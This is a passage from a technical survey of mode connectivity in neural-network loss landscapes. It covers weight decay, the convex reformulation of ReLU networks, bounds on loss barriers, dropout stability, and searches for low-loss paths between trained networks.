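Freeman and Bruna could prove connectedness only for one hidden layer, and they conjectured that deeper models need a different penalty. A short calculation for a linear network with two hidden layers and no biases supports this conjecture. The network's output is a product of three weight matrices, so moving a small distance ε from the origin changes the training loss by at most order ε³ but raises the penalty by order ε². The origin is therefore a strict local minimum of the penalized loss at every width. If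 β is small enough for some other network to have a lower penalized loss, the origin lies in a bad valley.

For example, the function (xyz − 1)² + 0.36(x² + y² + z²) is 1 at the origin and about 0.93 at its lowest point, but it reaches at least 1.049 somewhere on every path between the two. The same argument applies to ReLU and leaky-ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers and no biases. Nguyen's theorems for such networks therefore do not extend to ordinary weight decay, however wide the first layer is.

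### Rewriting the ReLU problem as a convex one

This obstacle does not arise for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and much more is known about them. *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) studies them using Pilanci and Ergen's 2020 reformulation, which applies to networks with a single output.

A neuron's activation pattern is the list of training samples on which its total input is zero or positive. For weight vectors w with the same pattern, the neuron's features are linear in w. The neuron's contribution to the output depends only on the sign of v and on the vector z = |v|w. For a given z, the lowest penalty is β‖z‖, because (v² + ‖w‖²)/2 is at least |v|‖w‖, with equality when the neuron is balanced.

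Two neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of v can merge into one by adding their z vectors. This does not change the output, and by the triangle inequality it does not raise the penalty. One vector for each pattern and sign is therefore enough. Write pᵢ for the vector with pattern i and a positive output weight, and qᵢ for the one with a negative output weight. The problem becomes to minimise

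φ(Σ DᵢX(pᵢ − qᵢ)) + β Σ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖),

where X holds the training inputs, Dᵢ replaces the rows of inactive samples with zeros, and pᵢ and qᵢ must be compatible with pattern i. The objective and the constraints are both convex.

We turn a solution back into a network by making each non-zero pᵢ a neuron with incoming weights pᵢ/√‖pᵢ‖ and output weight √‖pᵢ‖. For example, p = (0, 4) becomes a neuron with incoming weights (0, 2) and output weight 2. Each non-zero qᵢ becomes a neuron in the same way, except that its output weight is negative.

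The solutions of a convex problem always form a connected set. However, the number of patterns can grow like N^d for d inputs, and a network can represent only solutions with no more non-zero vectors than it has neurons. This limit excludes some solutions from the convex set, and the remaining set can be disconnected.

### From isolated networks to a connected set

If φ is strictly convex, as squared error is, all optimal networks give the same outputs on the training samples. For each pattern and sign, the optimal vectors can also point in only one direction, so only their lengths can vary. The possible lengths form a polytope, a bounded convex set with flat faces.

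Kim and colleagues define two critical widths, m* and M*, as the smallest and largest numbers of active neurons in an optimal network whose active neurons have linearly independent features. M* is at most N. Their theorem covers only the optimal set and describes how it changes with width, excluding the trivial case in which the zero network is the only optimum.

| Width | Set of optimal networks |
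|---|---|
| m* | Finitely many isolated points |
| m* + 1 or more | Paths join some optimal networks |
| M* | Disconnected, with at least one isolated point |
| M* + 1 or more | No isolated points, and a path joins each network to all its permuted copies |
| The smaller of m* + M* and N + 1, or more | Connected |

Their example has two training samples, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1. The penalty includes the neurons' biases, and β = 0.1. The training loss is half the sum of squared errors. Every optimal network outputs 0.95 on both samples, and each of its neurons is one of three kinds.

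| Neuron | Direction (slope, bias) | Feature at −√3 | Feature at √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Left | (−√3/2, 1/2) | 2 | 0 |
| Right | (√3/2, 1/2) | 0 | 2 |

A flat neuron of length 0.95 gives the required outputs, and so do a left and a right neuron together, each of length 0.475. The total length is 0.95 in both cases, so the penalty is the same. Here m* is 1, M* is 2, and the last threshold in the theorem is 3.

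At width 1 there is one optimal network, with a single flat neuron. At width 2, the network can divide the flat neuron's length between its two neurons in any proportion, so these optimal networks form a continuous arc. The left-right pair and its swapped copy are isolated points, because mixing the flat and left-right solutions requires three neurons: one flat, one left and one right. At width 3 this is possible, and a path can shorten the flat neuron from 0.95 to zero while the left and right neurons each grow to 0.475 and the penalised loss stays at 0.0975.

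The path between permuted copies also needs a spare neuron, but unlike in the earlier proofs, this neuron cannot take on its new incoming weights in advance, because they would add to the penalty. Instead, all of its weights grow from zero together. If the old neuron's weights are scaled by √(1 − t) and the spare neuron takes on √t times the original weights as t goes from 0 to 1, the two neurons' contributions always add up to the original contribution, and their penalties add up to the original penalty.

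### Every sublevel set at width N + 1

Kim and colleagues also prove that, for one hidden layer and one output, every sublevel set of the penalised loss is connected at width N + 1 or more. Earlier work by Haeffele, Vidal and others showed that every starting point has a path to some global minimum along which the loss never increases. The set of global minima is connected at this width, so the paths from any two points in a sublevel set can be joined without leaving it.

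The proof that the optimal set is connected works by gradually exchanging the neurons of one optimal network for those of another. At an optimum, lengthening any neuron in use lowers the training loss, to first order, by as much as it raises the penalty. So any change of lengths that leaves the outputs the same also leaves the total length the same. In the example, one unit of the flat neuron can be replaced with half a unit each of left and right without changing the training loss or the penalty. Kim and colleagues show that such exchanges never need more than N + 1 active neurons at a time.

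The width N + 1 matches Nguyen's result without the penalty, but for networks with several outputs, the width known to suffice is larger. For c outputs and squared error, Kim and colleagues prove that at width Nc + 1, non-increasing paths lead from every point to every global minimum, which again makes every sublevel set connected. With 60,000 samples and ten outputs, this is 600,001 neurons instead of 60,001, though they do not show that so many are necessary.

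Bad local minima remain at width N + 1 in Kim and colleagues' own example, although they write, citing Haeffele and Vidal, that all local minima are global at that width. Suppose all three neurons point right, have positive output weights, and have a total length of 0.475. The network outputs 0.95 on the right sample and zero on the left one, and no small change to the weights makes any neuron respond to the left sample. This is a local minimum with a penalised loss of about 0.549, far above the global minimum of 0.0975. The same construction with more neurons gives such a minimum at every larger width.

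A path still leads out without increasing the penalised loss. It first merges the three neurons into one at constant penalised loss, which leaves two neurons with all weights at zero. One of these can then grow in the left direction, and the penalised loss falls to 0.0975. Gradient descent does not make the initial merge. When Kim and colleagues ran it on this problem at widths 3 and 5, some runs found an optimal network and others got stuck at a local minimum. Runs got stuck less often at width 5.

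The penalty makes the landscape much less favourable by another measure. Boursier and colleagues divide the parameter space into regions in which every neuron keeps its activation pattern and the sign of its output weight. They prove that nearly every region contains a global minimum and no bad local minimum once the width is on the order of N^d or 2^N, whichever is smaller, up to a logarithmic factor. For orthogonal inputs, a width of this order is also necessary. With 20 orthogonal samples, 21 neurons are enough to connect every sublevel set, but this guarantee about regions requires about a million neurons.

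Without the penalty, a width of order N/d is already enough to make regions with bad minima rare. Boursier and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of solutions, since many networks fit the data but few do so with the smallest possible weights. They count every region equally regardless of its volume, so their result does not directly give the chance that a random starting point lies in a good region.

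### Inputs on a line

In *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, Eshima and Yamada (2026) give an exact description of the optimal set for networks whose inputs are single numbers. Their ReLU networks have one hidden layer, one output and no biases, and the output is divided by a number α. The loss is half the sum of squared errors, and the inputs include both positive and negative values. Without biases, each neuron responds only to inputs with the same sign as its incoming weight.

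For each of the two groups of inputs, we multiply each input by its target and add up the products. The group needs a neuron only if the size of this sum exceeds αβ. If neither group needs one, the zero network is the only optimum. Otherwise, let M be the number of groups that need a neuron, which is one or two. By the theorem, the optimal set is finite at width M and connected at every larger width. The theorem does not cover higher sublevel sets.

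Three neurons are therefore always enough to connect the optimal set, however many samples there are. They are also enough without the penalty. In that case, the set of best fits has exactly two pieces at width 2 if both groups need a neuron.

The extra neuron matters because the optimal networks with the fewest active neurons are all permuted copies of one another. With one inactive neuron, any two neurons can swap positions, and merging surplus neurons turns every other optimal network into one of these copies. For example, with inputs 1 and −1, both with target 1, no output scaling, and β below 1, the optimal set at width 2 consists of two networks that are swapped copies of each other. At width 3, one positive, one negative and one inactive neuron can be arranged in six ways, and six arcs join the resulting networks into a closed loop.

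The richer sequence of widths in Kim and colleagues' example, which also has one-dimensional inputs, comes from its biases. A bias acts as a second input and lets different combinations of neurons produce the same outputs with the same weight-decay penalty.

Weight decay shrinks the optimal set considerably. Eshima and Yamada show that, for networks of sufficiently large width n, this set has dimension 2n − 2 and is unbounded without the penalty. With a penalty weak enough to leave both groups in use, it has dimension n − 2 and is bounded. At width 1,000, that is 998 dimensions instead of 1,998, in a space of 2,000 parameters.

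They also let α and β vary with width, for inputs of any dimension and any loss that is convex in the outputs. If αβ grows as a power of the width, as it does when the output is an average over the neurons and β stays fixed, the zero network is the only global minimum once the network is wide enough. This is because moving from zero to θ lowers the training loss by at most a constant times ‖θ‖²/α, which is less than the added penalty of (β/2)‖θ‖² once αβ is large enough.

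In that regime every sublevel set is connected, because the penalised loss falls along the straight line from any network to the zero network. Multiplying all the weights by √t multiplies both the outputs and the penalty by t, and the penalised loss is a convex function of t that is lowest at t = 0. There are therefore no bad local minima, and the only minimum is the zero network, which outputs zero for every input.

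Eshima and Yamada trained such networks on MNIST and on a small data set on sailing-yacht resistance. With SGD, the weights collapsed to zero when β was greater than 1/α. They did not collapse with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. AdamW does not minimise the penalised loss, which may explain part of the difference. But in the yacht experiment, ordinary Adam also avoided the collapse, even though the penalty was included in the loss. Where the theorem applies, there is no local minimum other than zero where Adam could have got stuck, so the shape of the landscape cannot explain its different result. Eshima and Yamada leave the explanation open.

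## Bounds on how far the loss must rise between two solutions

The layers of practical networks usually have far fewer neurons than the number of training samples, N, so theorems that require about N neurons do not cover them. Well below that width, some training sets disconnect the sublevel sets of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, so connectedness cannot be guaranteed for all data. Moreover, a barrier of 0.000001 disconnects a sublevel set just as a barrier of 10 does. An upper bound on the barrier distinguishes these cases, and it can shrink gradually as the network widens. Freeman and Bruna therefore asked how much the loss must rise along a path between two networks.

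Two solutions can be connected by a path through the zero network, along which the loss never exceeds the largest of the two endpoint losses and the loss of always outputting zero. With cross-entropy, always outputting zero gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 for two classes and log 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten. A theorem about barriers is informative only if it improves on this crude bound.

Some of the better bounds apply to any two networks in a sublevel set, while others apply only to networks with a property that training tends to produce.

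### Any two networks in a sublevel set

Freeman and Bruna's theorem covers networks with n inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and a single output. Each neuron's incoming weight vector has length at most 1, and the loss is the squared error plus a penalty κ(|v₁| + … + |vₘ|) on the output weights. Let e(l) be the lowest penalised loss that l neurons can reach.

Suppose two such networks, A and B, have penalised loss at most λ. The path between them starts from A as follows:

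1. The hidden weights stay fixed while the output weights move in a straight line to their best values. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it does not rise.
2. The network moves to a compressed version of itself, which uses at most m − l neurons. Each incoming weight vector may turn by a small angle a to make the compression better.
3. At least l neurons are now inactive. They take on the incoming weights of the best l-neuron network, at constant loss.
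4. The output weights move in a straight line from the compressed network to the small one.

The same steps lead from B to the small network, so the path follows them in reverse to reach B. Only step 2 changes hidden and output weights together, so convexity does not bound the loss during that step, which adds a rise roughly proportional to a. The theorem states that the penalised loss on the path never exceeds max(λ, ε). Here ε is the largest of the losses after step 1, the losses of the two compressed networks, and e(l), plus the rise from step 2, with l and a chosen to minimise the total.

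The printed proof has a small gap because the two halves of the path can leave the small network in different positions in the layer. Baturin supplies the missing rearrangement, which uses an inactive neuron as a buffer.

The bound is useful only if wide networks are compressible. Stretching an active neuron's weight vector to length 1 and shrinking its output weight to match leaves the output unchanged and lowers the penalty, so we can assume that all the vectors lie on the unit sphere. Because the sphere has limited room, some vectors must point in nearly the same direction if there are enough neurons, and those neurons can be merged. Suppose two neurons have weight vectors 0.1 apart and output weights 0.3 and 0.2. Replacing both with the first neuron, now with an output weight of 0.5, keeps the penalty the same and changes the output on an input of length 1 by at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

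Freeman and Bruna conclude from this that the rise is of order m^(−1/n) and that the sublevel sets "become connected at all energy levels". Their proof shows only that the rise tends to zero. The loss added by removing neurons in the proof falls more slowly than m^(−1/n), and the proof gives no rate at which e(l) approaches its limit. A rise that tends to zero also does not guarantee that the sublevel sets are connected at any particular width.

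### Explicit rates

Baturin keeps the same kind of network but replaces squared error with any convex loss that is Lipschitz in the output. Lipschitz means that changing the output by t changes the loss by at most Lt, for some constant L. Two-class cross-entropy satisfies this with L = 1, but squared error does not because its slope grows without limit.

The penalty caps the output weights. If the unpenalised loss is never negative, a network with penalised loss at most λ has output weights whose sizes add up to at most λ/κ. Merging a cluster of neurons whose directions are at most δ apart then raises the loss by at most LRδλ/κ, where R is the largest root-mean-square size of the inputs along any direction. Merging changes only the output weights, so the path is a straight line, and convexity bounds the loss along it.

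The last step is to find a tight cluster of neurons. About m/(l + 1) patches, each of diameter of order ((l + 1)/m)^(1/(n−1)), can cover the unit sphere in n dimensions. Since m neurons lie on the sphere, some patch contains at least l + 1 neurons, and merging l + 1 of them into one frees l neurons.

Let e∞ be the limit of e(l) as l grows. For n ≥ 2 and any fixed λ above e∞, Baturin proves that a constant C exists such that, at every sufficiently large width, a path joins any two networks with penalised loss at most λ without exceeding

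λ + C·m^(−1/(n−1)).

The number l stays fixed in this argument, because some finite network already has a loss below λ. Near the optimum, l has to grow with the width. To see how fast, take a very wide network that is close to optimal and pick l of its neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their output weights. The average of their suitably scaled outputs differs from the full output by an amount of order 1/√l, so e(l) is within order 1/√l of e∞. The total rise is then at most of order

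1/√l + (l/m)^(1/(n−1)).

Choosing l of order m^(2/(n+1)) makes the two terms equal and gives a rise of order m^(−1/(n+1)). This holds even between two global minima. With one input, the weight of a neuron without a bias can have only two directions, so every network reduces to two active neurons. All sublevel sets are then exactly connected at width 4 or more.

Halving the first bound requires a network 2^(n−1) times as wide, and halving the second requires one 2^(n+1) times as wide.

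| Inputs | Factor at a fixed level | Factor near the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 101 | 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 | 2^102 ≈ 5.1 × 10^30 |

With 101 inputs, these bounds shrink only at widths far larger than any training set, whereas N + 1 neurons are already enough for exact connectedness in comparable models. Baturin notes that the rate can be pessimistic if the neurons' directions lie in a lower-dimensional set. In numerical tests with up to four inputs, merging always raised the loss by less than a tenth of the proven bound.

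The exponential dependence on n comes from merging neighbouring neurons. We can avoid it by dropping the l neurons with the smallest output weights instead of looking for a cluster. These weights make up at most a fraction l/m of the total, so dropping the neurons raises the loss by at most LR(λ/κ)(l/m), whatever the number of inputs. The rest of Baturin's path is unchanged. The rise is then of order 1/m at a fixed level and, with l of order m^(2/3), of order m^(−1/3) near the optimum. These rates match Baturin's for two inputs and are better for more than two. Doubling the width halves the fixed-level bound even with 101 inputs, although the constants still depend on the data.

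For two-class cross-entropy with R = 1, κ = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, for example, the output weights add up to at most 50. If 20 neurons are enough for a penalised loss of 0.5, a network with 100,000 neurons can free 20 neurons while raising the loss by at most 50 × 20/100,000 = 0.01. On the path through the zero network, the loss rises by 0.19. The new bound is smaller than this for networks with more than about 5,200 neurons.

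### What the penalty contributes

These bounds cover every pair of networks in a sublevel set, including badly trained ones, but only for a restricted model that penalizes large output weights and limits the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector. Both restrictions are necessary. Without the penalty, two neurons with almost equal incoming weight vectors could have output weights of 1,000 and −1,000. Together they might contribute little, but removing either one alone would change the output drastically. Without the length limit, scaling up a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its output weight to match could reduce the penalty almost to zero without changing the network's output.

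Freeman and Bruna considered their combination of a length limit and a penalty an artefact of the proof, and conjectured that other penalties would give similar results. Weight decay gives a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. The penalised loss is convex along the path if balanced neurons shrink and grow by the square-root scaling from the section on weight decay. Dropping the smallest neurons and switching to a small network then work as above, without a limit on the length of the weights.

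They also thought an extension to several layers was within reach. With ordinary weight decay, this extension fails for arbitrary endpoints, because the zero network is a strict local minimum for ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers and no biases. The constants in the argument for this do not depend on the width, so on any path from the zero network to one with a lower penalised loss, the loss must rise by at least a fixed positive amount, however wide the networks are. Baturin's theorem came ten years after Freeman and Bruna's and still covers only one hidden layer.

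The vanishing bounds are consistent with the earlier theorem that, for any chosen width, some data distribution produces a high barrier. That theorem has no penalty and lets the distribution change with the width, while these bounds apply to a fixed distribution as the network widens.

### Networks that survive losing half their neurons

Results for deep networks restrict the endpoints instead. In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) start by observing that trained networks often tolerate damage. Their main condition is named after dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

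A network is ε-dropout stable if, for every hidden layer i, we can zero the outputs of at least half the neurons in each hidden layer from i upward without raising the loss by more than ε. We may multiply the outputs of the remaining neurons in those layers by a common factor, and we leave the layers below i intact. Only one choice of neurons and factor has to work for each i, so a network can be stable even if most random choices raise the loss by more than ε.

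If two ReLU networks of the same shape are ε-dropout stable, there is a path between them along which the loss never rises more than ε above the higher endpoint loss. The theorem holds for any convex loss function and for both training and population loss, and it has no width requirement that depends on N.

With one hidden layer, each network first moves its output weights to the version that uses half the neurons. The two halved networks then fit side by side in one layer, and the output weights can switch from one to the other. With two hidden layers, we cannot simply fade out half of the first layer, because the second layer responds nonlinearly. The proof uses idle neurons to build a replacement first:

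1. The output weights move in a straight line until only half of the second layer contributes.
2. In the idle half of the second layer, we build a copy of the active half that takes input only from the first-layer neurons we want to keep.
3. The output weights switch to this copy. The loss is convex along the switch, and dropout stability limits its value at the end.
4. The original half is now idle, so we overwrite it with the same copy, switch back at constant loss, and clear the other half.
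5. The unwanted first-layer neurons no longer affect anything, and their incoming weights can go to zero.

For deeper networks, the proof repeats this step one layer at a time, working downwards, so the number of straight segments grows in proportion to the depth. Once each network uses only half the neurons in every layer, eight more segments connect the two. For convolutional networks, the same proof works with whole filters in place of neurons.

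Some restriction on the endpoints is unavoidable. For every width m, Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a data set that two ReLU neurons can fit perfectly but for which the global minima of a network with m neurons are not all connected. One perfect fit uses two neurons, one of them with a negative output weight, and another uses all m neurons with positive output weights. On any path between them, some output weight has to cross zero while the others are positive, and such a network cannot fit the data. The same obstacle creates Venturi and colleagues' bad valleys. Changing the data can raise or lower the barrier. The construction needs more than 3m samples, so it is consistent with the theorems for width N + 1. For m ≥ 4, the first fit is dropout stable with ε = 0, so the second is not, because otherwise the two would be connected.

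### How trained networks did on the test

Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST without dropout. Each network had three layers of 32 filters. They sampled 20 random subnetworks per trial and kept the best. The networks were fairly dropout stable, more so when the subnetworks kept more than half the filters.

In a larger test, they trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with dropout. The training loss stayed fairly low along their constructed path between two of these networks. On the straight line between the same networks, the loss reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10 per cent. That loss is slightly higher than the roughly 2.30 at the zero network, which the crude path passes through. Networks trained without dropout were similarly robust except in the first few layers.

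The VGG-11 path relies on a stronger property, noise stability, which requires that random disturbances in one layer fade relative to the signal in later layers. If the quantities that measure this fading do not change with width, the bound on the rise falls as one over the square root of the narrowest layer's width, apart from logarithmic factors. The path then has ten segments at any depth. If a much narrower network can also fit the data, removing a fraction p of the neurons is enough, and the bound shrinks in proportion to √p. The narrow network is placed in the freed neurons, where the paths from the two solutions meet, as in Freeman and Bruna's proof. In the MNIST tests p was 0.2, which left room for a network with six filters per layer, and networks only a few filters wide reached low loss.

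### Why wide networks trained by SGD become dropout stable

These theorems assume dropout stability. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that it holds for very wide networks trained by SGD with squared-error loss, when each training example is used only once and the output is the average of the neurons' contributions instead of their sum.

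When such a network is wide and the steps are small, its neurons behave almost like independent draws from one probability distribution that changes during training. The network's output is then close to a sample average. Half of a large sample has nearly the same average as the whole, so removing half the neurons and rescaling the rest changes the output little. If k neurons remain, the loss changes by order √(log k / k), plus a term that goes to zero with the step size. The number of neurons removed does not matter, provided the choice of neurons does not depend on the training run.

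For two networks with one hidden layer of width m, the theorem gives a path of seven straight segments on which, with high probability, the population loss exceeds the higher endpoint loss by at most about

K·exp(KT³)·(√(log m / m) + √(s(n + log m))).

Here s is the step size, n is the number of incoming weights per neuron, T is the number of steps times the step size (the larger product if the runs differ), and K is a constant that depends on the data, the activation function and the settings. The two runs can use different samples, different starting distributions and different numbers of steps. Increasing the number of neurons from 1,000 to about 4,900 is enough to halve the first term, whatever the number of inputs.

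The factor in front makes the bound useless as a numerical guarantee. With K = 1 and T = 3, the factor is already about 5 × 10^11. Shevchenko and Mondelli point out that all existing analyses of this kind depend exponentially on T, but that the dependence was mild in their experiments, where T = 1 was enough to bring the error on CIFAR-10 below 16 per cent.

For networks with at least three hidden layers, the first term becomes √((n + log m)/m), where n is now the largest of the input, output and internal signal dimensions. The width must therefore be large compared with the input dimension, but need not grow exponentially with it. This version requires the first and last layers to keep their random starting weights throughout training, which Shevchenko and Mondelli regard as a limitation of the analysis.

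The experiments used ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss and trained every layer over many passes through the data, so they go beyond what the theorems cover. The CIFAR-10 networks received features from a pretrained VGG-16 instead of raw pixels. At 3,200 neurons per layer, removing half the neurons raised the test error from under 2 per cent to about 3 on MNIST, and from under 14 to under 16 on CIFAR-10. Removing neurons hurt deeper networks more. At 12,800 neurons per layer, the error rose by 0.35 percentage points for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, but by 3.6 points for one with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10.

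They also connected two networks of width 3,200 by a path, after starting the networks with weights from differently shaped distributions. The classification error stayed roughly constant along the path. The trained weights still had different distributions, so neither network was a reordered copy of the other.

### Retraining the remaining neurons

Dropout stability allows only one adjustment after neurons are removed, a common scaling factor. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021), in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, noticed that the path does not need this restriction. Any low-loss network that fits into the idle neurons can be built there, even if it is not a copy of an existing one.

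In their theorem, we choose at least half the neurons in each hidden layer of an endpoint. We feed the outputs of each layer's chosen neurons into a new subnetwork, whose width in each higher hidden layer equals the number of neurons not chosen there. We can train all of this subnetwork's weights from scratch. We also train one subnetwork on the raw inputs. If every subnetwork, for both endpoints, can reach a loss no higher than the higher endpoint loss, then a path joins the endpoints on which the loss exceeds that value by an arbitrarily small amount. If some subnetworks can't, the bound is set by the highest subnetwork loss instead. Every dropout-stable network meets this condition with the same ε, because its halved versions are among the allowed subnetworks.

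The subnetwork on the raw inputs does not depend on either endpoint, so the path can go from one endpoint to this subnetwork and then to the other endpoint. Low-loss paths therefore exist partly because a network of half the width can fit the same data.

This raises the question of how large a subnetwork must be to fit N samples. Two consecutive layers with about √N neurons each have about N weights between them, which is enough for a ReLU network to reproduce N arbitrary targets. Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove that only the last two hidden layers have to be wide, with a number of neurons of order √N. The endpoints must also meet three conditions:

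- Removing some neurons from the last hidden layer and choosing new output weights raises the loss by at most ε.
- Half the neurons in the layer before it give features in generic position, meaning that no hyperplane in d dimensions contains more than d of the feature vectors.
- In each earlier layer, different samples still have different features after the removal of one neuron.

The path then rises by at most ε, plus an arbitrarily small amount.

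The constants make the required width much larger than √N. The product of the width of the second-last hidden layer and the number of neurons removed from the last one must be at least about 8N times the number of outputs. For 60,000 samples and ten outputs, with two layers of equal width and half of the last one removed, each layer needs 3,120 neurons. That is far fewer than the 60,001 in the theorem on connected sublevel sets, but about 13 times √60,000.

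The required width does not depend on N if the features are good enough. Suppose a classifier has c classes and at least 2c neurons in every hidden layer. Suppose also that after removing c suitable neurons from each layer, the remaining features are linearly separable, meaning that for each class some hyperplane separates its samples from all the others. With cross-entropy, a path then joins two such networks with an arbitrarily small rise in the loss. For ten classes, 20 neurons per layer are enough for any number of samples. This works because c neurons can pass a separation of the classes on to the next layer, and scaling up the output weights then brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. However, the raw inputs must be linearly separable too, so a linear classifier could already fit the training set.

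Nguyen and colleagues compared the two conditions on ReLU networks trained without dropout until they classified every training sample correctly. They used a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 245 neurons for MNIST, another with five hidden layers of 500 neurons for CIFAR-10, and VGG-11. To test their own condition, they sampled 20 random halves of each layer and trained a subnetwork on each. To test dropout stability, they sampled 200 random halves and fitted the scaling factor. The retrained subnetworks came close to the original training loss at every layer. Removing neurons and rescaling worked near the output but raised the loss sharply in the first few layers. The pattern was similar on test data, so the retrained subnetworks had not merely memorised the training set.

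In experiments that varied the width of networks with two hidden layers, the retrained subnetworks reached nearly zero loss once each layer had about 200 neurons on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. Dropout stability required about 2,000 neurons per layer on MNIST, and CIFAR-10 networks with 3,000 were still far from dropout stable. Nguyen and colleagues relate the smaller widths to √N, but their theorem's width condition does not hold at 200 neurons. Real images are easier to fit than arbitrary targets, which probably explains why much smaller subnetworks were enough.

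These results cover deep networks of ordinary size because they connect only certain pairs of networks, not the whole sublevel set. Both networks in a pair must be checked against the result's conditions or, in Shevchenko and Mondelli's case, produced by a specific training procedure. A network stuck at a high loss may meet none of these conditions. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether more than two hidden layers of order √N neurons would connect every sublevel set, with no condition on the endpoints.

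## Numerical searches for low-loss paths

Where the theorems on connected sublevel sets do not apply, researchers can train two networks and search for a low-loss path between them. The search usually returns a chain of straight segments in parameter space. The highest loss on the chain, minus the higher of the two endpoint losses, is an upper bound on the barrier, because the barrier is the infimum of this difference over all paths.

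### Dynamic string sampling

Freeman and Bruna introduced dynamic string sampling, a search method that starts from two separately trained networks whose loss is at or below a chosen level.

1. Compute the loss along the straight segment between the two networks.
2. If the loss exceeds the level, take the network at the highest point of the segment and train it until its loss is below the level.
3. Make this network a bend in the path, and repeat the procedure on the two new segments.

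The search ends when the loss stays below the level on every segment. Starting from the midpoint is slower than starting from the highest point, but more stable where the loss is flat or noisy.

Suppose a network has two neurons with input weights w₁ and w₂, the activation z², both output weights fixed at 1, and one training sample with input 1 and target 1. Its loss is (w₁² + w₂² − 1)², so the perfect fits form a circle of radius 1. On the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the loss reaches its maximum of 0.25 at the midpoint. Gradient descent moves the midpoint straight outwards to the circle, at about (0.71, 0.71), which becomes the first bend in the path.

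| Bends | Highest loss on the path | Path length divided by straight distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 1.082 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 1.104 |

The path therefore needs no bends at a level of 0.3, one at 0.1, and three at 0.01. As the level falls towards zero, the path approaches a quarter circle, whose relative length is 1.111.

Freeman and Bruna used this relative length to measure how far a loss is from convex. If the loss is convex, the straight segment never exceeds the level and the relative length is 1. The search does not look for the shortest path, so its result can overstate how curved the sublevel set is.

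They trained small sigmoid networks on two regression tasks, convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a recurrent network to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The search connected the networks in all five tasks. The relative length of the paths stayed low at high loss levels. Below some threshold it grew, and the paths needed increasingly many bends. They call this growth exponential in the abstract, but for the image networks it roughly followed a power law. MNIST paths stayed short even for networks close to the best accuracy of the time, whereas CIFAR-10 paths were already long at a modest 80 per cent accuracy. Penn Treebank networks were easy to connect at high perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and the paths were longer at lower perplexity.

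All these losses were computed on a restricted test set, so the paths do not directly bound barriers in the training loss. The experiments also cover only the pairs that Freeman and Bruna trained, so their conclusion that the level sets "remain connected throughout all the learning phase" goes beyond the evidence.

A failed search does not prove that two networks are disconnected. In the network with three hidden neurons described earlier, the loss along one segment stayed high however long the search ran, but the same would happen for a connected pair on which the search converges slowly. Freeman and Bruna consider repeated failures highly suggestive of a real disconnection but accept that experiments cannot prove one. The search can also require too much computation to finish, since in the worst case the number of new networks grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In practice that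 number usually rose, levelled off and then fell, at least until the loss level became too low.

### A certificate for the loss between sampled points

A successful search can also mislead, because it evaluates the loss at only finitely many points and the loss could be higher between them. Baturin bounds how much higher for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The bound uses a number K, calculated from the weights at the two ends of a segment, such that the loss changes by at most K times the fraction of the segment travelled. With G equally spaced sample points, every point on the segment is within 1/(2(G − 1)) of a sample, so the loss never exceeds the highest sampled value by more than K/(2(G − 1)). With 513 points and K = 1, this correction is less than 0.001. The bound is mathematically exact, although the program evaluates it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

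Baturin tested the penalised model from his theorem on barriers. He used three training sets of 384 points each, with one, two and four inputs, and generated the targets with a teacher network of 512 neurons. The main runs used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For each training set and each width (8, 16, 32, 64 and 128), he trained ten separate groups of eight networks. From each group he selected three pairs of networks at each of two loss levels, giving 900 pairs in total. One level was the same at every width, and the other depended on the losses that training reached at each width.

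For each pair, he compared the straight segment, a path found by a certified version of dynamic string sampling, and the path from his proof, which merges similar neurons and passes through a narrow network. On each segment of the proof's path, either the output stays constant or only the output weights change, so the highest loss is at an end of the segment. This path therefore needs no correction between sampled points.

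At width 8, some pairs with two or four inputs had large gaps. At widths of 16 or more, the better of the two constructed paths rose at most 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ above the level for each of the 720 pairs. The straight segments rose by 0.0027 to 0.0955, with a median of 0.048. These figures are for the penalised training loss and are measured from the chosen level. That level is at or above both endpoint losses, so the rise above the higher endpoint can be somewhat larger.

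The experiment doesn't show how fast barriers shrink with width. The string search was set to keep the loss within 10⁻⁵ of the level, and the median rise was 9.94 × 10⁻⁶, just under that tolerance, so the results mostly reflect the setting. For 43.5 per cent of the pairs, at least one segment was still above the tolerance when the search reached its limit. The reported rises include those segments.

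Baturin repeated all 900 pairs with two-class cross-entropy and got weaker results. The table covers widths of 16 or more, with 360 pairs in each row.

| Loss and level | Largest rise on the better path | The same rise as a share of the level | Median straight-line rise as a share of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber, same level at all widths | 0.000016 | 0.14% | 225% |
| Huber, level follows width | 0.000017 | 0.14% | 214% |
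| Cross-entropy, same level at all widths | 0.0071 | 5.0% | 23% |
| Cross-entropy, level follows width | 0.102 | 79.6% | 60% |

The worst case was a rise of 0.102, at width 64 with four inputs. There may be a real barrier between those two networks, or both constructions may have missed a lower path.

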